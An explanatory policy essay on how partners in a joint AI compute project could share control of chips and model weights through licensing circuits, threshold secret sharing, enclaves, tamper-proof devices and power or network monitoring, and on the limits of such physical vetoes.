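In Petrie's design, each AI chip contains thousands of small circuits that control essential functions. When the chip starts up, each circuit has an allowance of zero. The circuit generates a random number, and whoever holds the authorising key signs a licence for that number. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops its part of the chip. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the next random number is different. Petrie estimates that ten thousand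 of these circuits would take up about half a per cent of a modern AI chip.

He suggests that a licence might require signatures from several parties. If six of the nine founders had to sign, any four could stop the machines by not signing, and New Zealand could no longer stop them alone.

Licences also change what happens in a deadlock. With an ordinary off switch, the machines run until a partner acts, but with licences they stop unless enough partners act. This favours a partner that is worried about misuse, though a broken cable could shut down the centre. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time for repairs but would also give a host that seized the centre those days to use the machines.

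*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme as a "pause button". Each chip would have a fixed budget of operations, and its user would need a new licence once the budget ran out.

These licensing circuits exist only as designs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of twenty hardware mechanisms and lists on-chip off-switches among those that still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough centres to have the new chips. Petrie mainly wants to stop a private group with perhaps a billion dollars from unlocking chips in secret. He treats protection against a state with physical access as a more ambitious goal, but the host of a joint project would be such a state.

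### Splitting a key among partners

A shutdown switch doesn't stop a host from copying the weights to other machines. Encryption protects the weights while they are stored, and partners can share control of the key through *secret sharing*, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. They split the key into shares and set a *threshold*, the number of shares needed to recover it. Any smaller number of shares reveals nothing about the key.

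Suppose any two of Arden, Brava and Corin should be able to unlock a model, and the key is the number 5. A trusted machine picks a random multiplier, here 3, and calculates 5 + 3x *modulo 17* for x = 1, 2 and 3, which means it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. Arden receives 8, Brava 11 and Corin 14. The machine then erases the key and the multiplier.

Any two of Arden, Brava and Corin can recover the key. Arden's and Brava's shares differ by 3 and their values of x differ by 1, so the multiplier is 3. Arden's share is the key plus one multiplier, so the key is 8 − 3 = 5. Arden and Corin get the same result because their shares differ by 6 and their values of x differ by 2, which also gives a multiplier of 3. Brava and Corin find the same multiplier and subtract it twice from Brava's share, which gives 11 − 6 = 5.

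Arden alone knows only that the key plus the multiplier leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The key could be 5 with a multiplier of 3, or 10 with a multiplier of 15, since 25 also leaves a remainder of 8. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one multiplier, so Arden's share reveals nothing about the key. In this small example, Arden could try all 17 keys on the file, but a typical real key has nearly 80 digits, which leaves far too many possibilities to try.

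Two shares are enough here because two points determine a straight line. For a higher threshold, the machine adds terms in x², x³ and so on, each with its own random multiplier, so a threshold of six requires five multipliers.

### Six shares out of nine

If MacAskill's nine founders held one share each and unlocking the weights took six shares, any four founders could block it, because the other five would be one share short. But six founders could unlock the weights without the United States, which is absent from 28 of the 84 possible groups of six.

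This does not match his voting rules. The United States could use its votes to block the release of the weights, but six allies could decrypt them anyway. An American government would be unlikely to accept that.

The designers could restore the American veto by making the key the sum of two numbers. The United States would hold one number, and each of the eight allies would hold a share of the other, with any five shares enough to reconstruct it. Unlocking the weights would then require the United States and at least five allies, which fits the condition in MacAskill's summary that six founders must agree.

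| Arrangement among the nine founders | Who can block use | Can the allies go ahead without the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| One shutdown switch each | Any founder | No |
| One key, all nine shares needed | Any founder | No |
| One key, any six shares needed | Any four founders | Yes, if six of the eight agree |
| Two-part key: the United States and five allies needed | The United States, or any four allies | No |

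The threshold also determines how many shares the founders can accidentally lose without losing access to the encrypted weights. With a threshold of six, they can lose three of the nine. If all nine are needed, losing one makes the weights permanently unusable.

Whoever combines the shares of a key holds the whole key and could decrypt the file again later. This is true of the server in *SMTFL* (2025), a scheme for training a model among parties that distrust one another. The server collects enough shares to recover the key, then decrypts the data itself.

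Cryptographers can avoid this by having the parties decrypt jointly. In *HE-OFT* (2026), the parties create a key together without any of them ever assembling it in full, and each contributes a share to the decryption. The method allows the number of parties needed for decryption to be set at two or more, although the tested version required all of them. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports a working example in which three sites jointly fitted a statistical model to lymphoma data. All three had to help decrypt each result, so each site had a veto. The results matched an unencrypted calculation to within two trillionths.

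Joint decryption works well for a small set of results. If the founders used it to unlock a model's weights, the weights would still be readable somewhere. They could instead run the model on encrypted numbers, but this would take far more computing power.

### Protecting weights while the model runs

While a model runs, its weights ordinarily have to be readable inside the chips, and whoever controls those chips may be able to keep a copy. That copy would still work even if the founders later withdrew their consent. A split key therefore protects a stored model much better than a model that is constantly serving customers.

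A *secure enclave*, a protected area in a processor, can isolate programs and data even from the machine's owner. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, and it produced certificates proving this, so each side had a technical veto over the computation. The evaluation took less than two hours.

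This is the closest test so far to what a joint project would need, but the conditions were easy. The model, GPT-2, dates from 2019, and both it and the questions were already public, so neither side had anything to gain by cheating. Beers and Toner say that the largest models will require significant engineering work, though they consider the basic research problems solved. Ansari is more cautious, pointing to repeated security flaws in earlier enclaves. Ansari adds that enclaves on AI chips could not yet protect a job spread over several chips, as frontier training is.

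Another approach is to ensure that no participant ever has all the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each participant holds a few layers of the model. At regular intervals, neighbouring participants change their weights in ways that cancel out, so the model gives the same answers but parts collected at different times no longer fit together. In tests on two models with roughly half a billion and 1.2 billion weights, ten thousand changes had almost no effect on accuracy. Making a change every thirty seconds added 3 per cent to the response time.

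Arden's language model is almost sixty times larger than the bigger of these. The method also assumes that nobody controls more than a small fraction of the machines, but half of MacAskill's machines would be in the United States. To use the method, the founders would have to spread the machines much more evenly, which would make the project less attractive to the US government.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several protections in one device. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checked everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets and could also disable the chip. A group of states could set the rules together. The second processor would block the chip unless its owner installed regular updates, for example every three months.

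The partners could require that weights leave the case only if they are encrypted and only approved devices can decrypt them. This would have stopped Arden's defence ministry from adapting the language institute's model on its own servers, because the ministry couldn't have decrypted the weights there. The partners could also place approved devices in each country, so that Brava could use the model privately without being able to copy or alter it.

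Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of these mechanisms is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. All the partners would also have to trust the factories that make the devices. According to *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, by CFG, the think tank behind the European "CERN for AI" design, nobody yet has a complete solution, and securing such mechanisms may be impossible. CFG suggests that the European project could develop them. Ansari finds no prototype of a system that starts a training run only when several parties have signed, and notes that nobody has settled what should happen if one of them fails to reply.

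### Checking which jobs have run

Partners can also let the machines run and monitor their use from outside. An AI chip draws power in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs a finished one (*inference*). Inspectors can detect the difference with a sensor clamped around the power cable.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether software could identify a chip's workload from physical side channels. They made 930 five-second recordings of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained to recognise.

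They then disguised training as inference in four ways, all of which slowed the training considerably. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training under three disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that would suit a joint centre better, because the partners need to record only permitted work. The software flags anything that doesn't resemble those recordings. On a test day it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

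The method depends on the quality of the reference recordings. If the recordings leave out some permitted work, the software will usually raise so many alarms that everyone notices. If they contain forbidden training, the software may later miss such training without any sign of a fault. The partners should therefore supervise the recording together.

Both studies used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, so the results may not hold for a centre with thousands of chips. Even a perfect sensor of this kind could not show Brava whether Arden was training a model to find tanks or tumours, though it could show that Arden was training a model when it had declared only inference.

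Inspectors could learn more from the data that enter and leave the centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The gateway computes a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, of each piece of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator stores the data. The inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing them to the inspectors. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

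The gateway does not require a processor that both sides trust, which matters when each suspects the other's suppliers. Cankaya and colleagues have not built one, but they expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would cover only the cables, so guards would still have to stop anyone from taking a model out on a portable drive.

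Partners could also check whether the host had moved any chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. This can detect a violation but not prevent it. Governments could test the method on export controls before relying on it in an international AI agreement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, outlines six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on technology: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that operators will probably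 be able to get around the technical checks until research advances.

Methods that rely on people are available sooner and suit a joint installation particularly well. Brava can put its own engineers in the control room, as Australia does at Pine Gap, instead of waiting for a new generation of chips. These engineers could ask why a job was running, which can't be learned from a power meter.

### What a physical veto cannot reach

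Physical controls do not solve the dual-use problem. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches software for security flaws, which its user may want to repair or exploit. Their device could limit who uses a model, on which machines and with how much computing power, but it could not enforce a ban on military purposes when the permitted and forbidden jobs are technically identical. The partners would still need someone with the right to determine whether a use is permitted.

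Brava's best option is therefore probably to turn the purpose rule into a rule about machines, such as one that lets the model run only on approved devices in civilian buildings. A civilian ministry could still pass its results to the army, but the army could no longer adapt the model in secret.

Physical controls also don't cover machines unknown to the partners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips. Arden's defence ministry needed only 64 chips to adapt the language model. A search for hidden computers would probably miss so few chips, so keeping the weights encrypted matters more than finding every machine that could run the model.

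A host state can still seize the site. If the weights were encrypted, it would get a file it could not read, and the chips would work for only a few days before their licences expired. But if the model was in use at the time, the host might also obtain a readable copy. If it had its own supply of chips, it could run that copy elsewhere, and its partners could not stop it with their switches and keys. Petrie and colleagues accept that a country able to produce chips could gradually leave such a system by making chips without the device.
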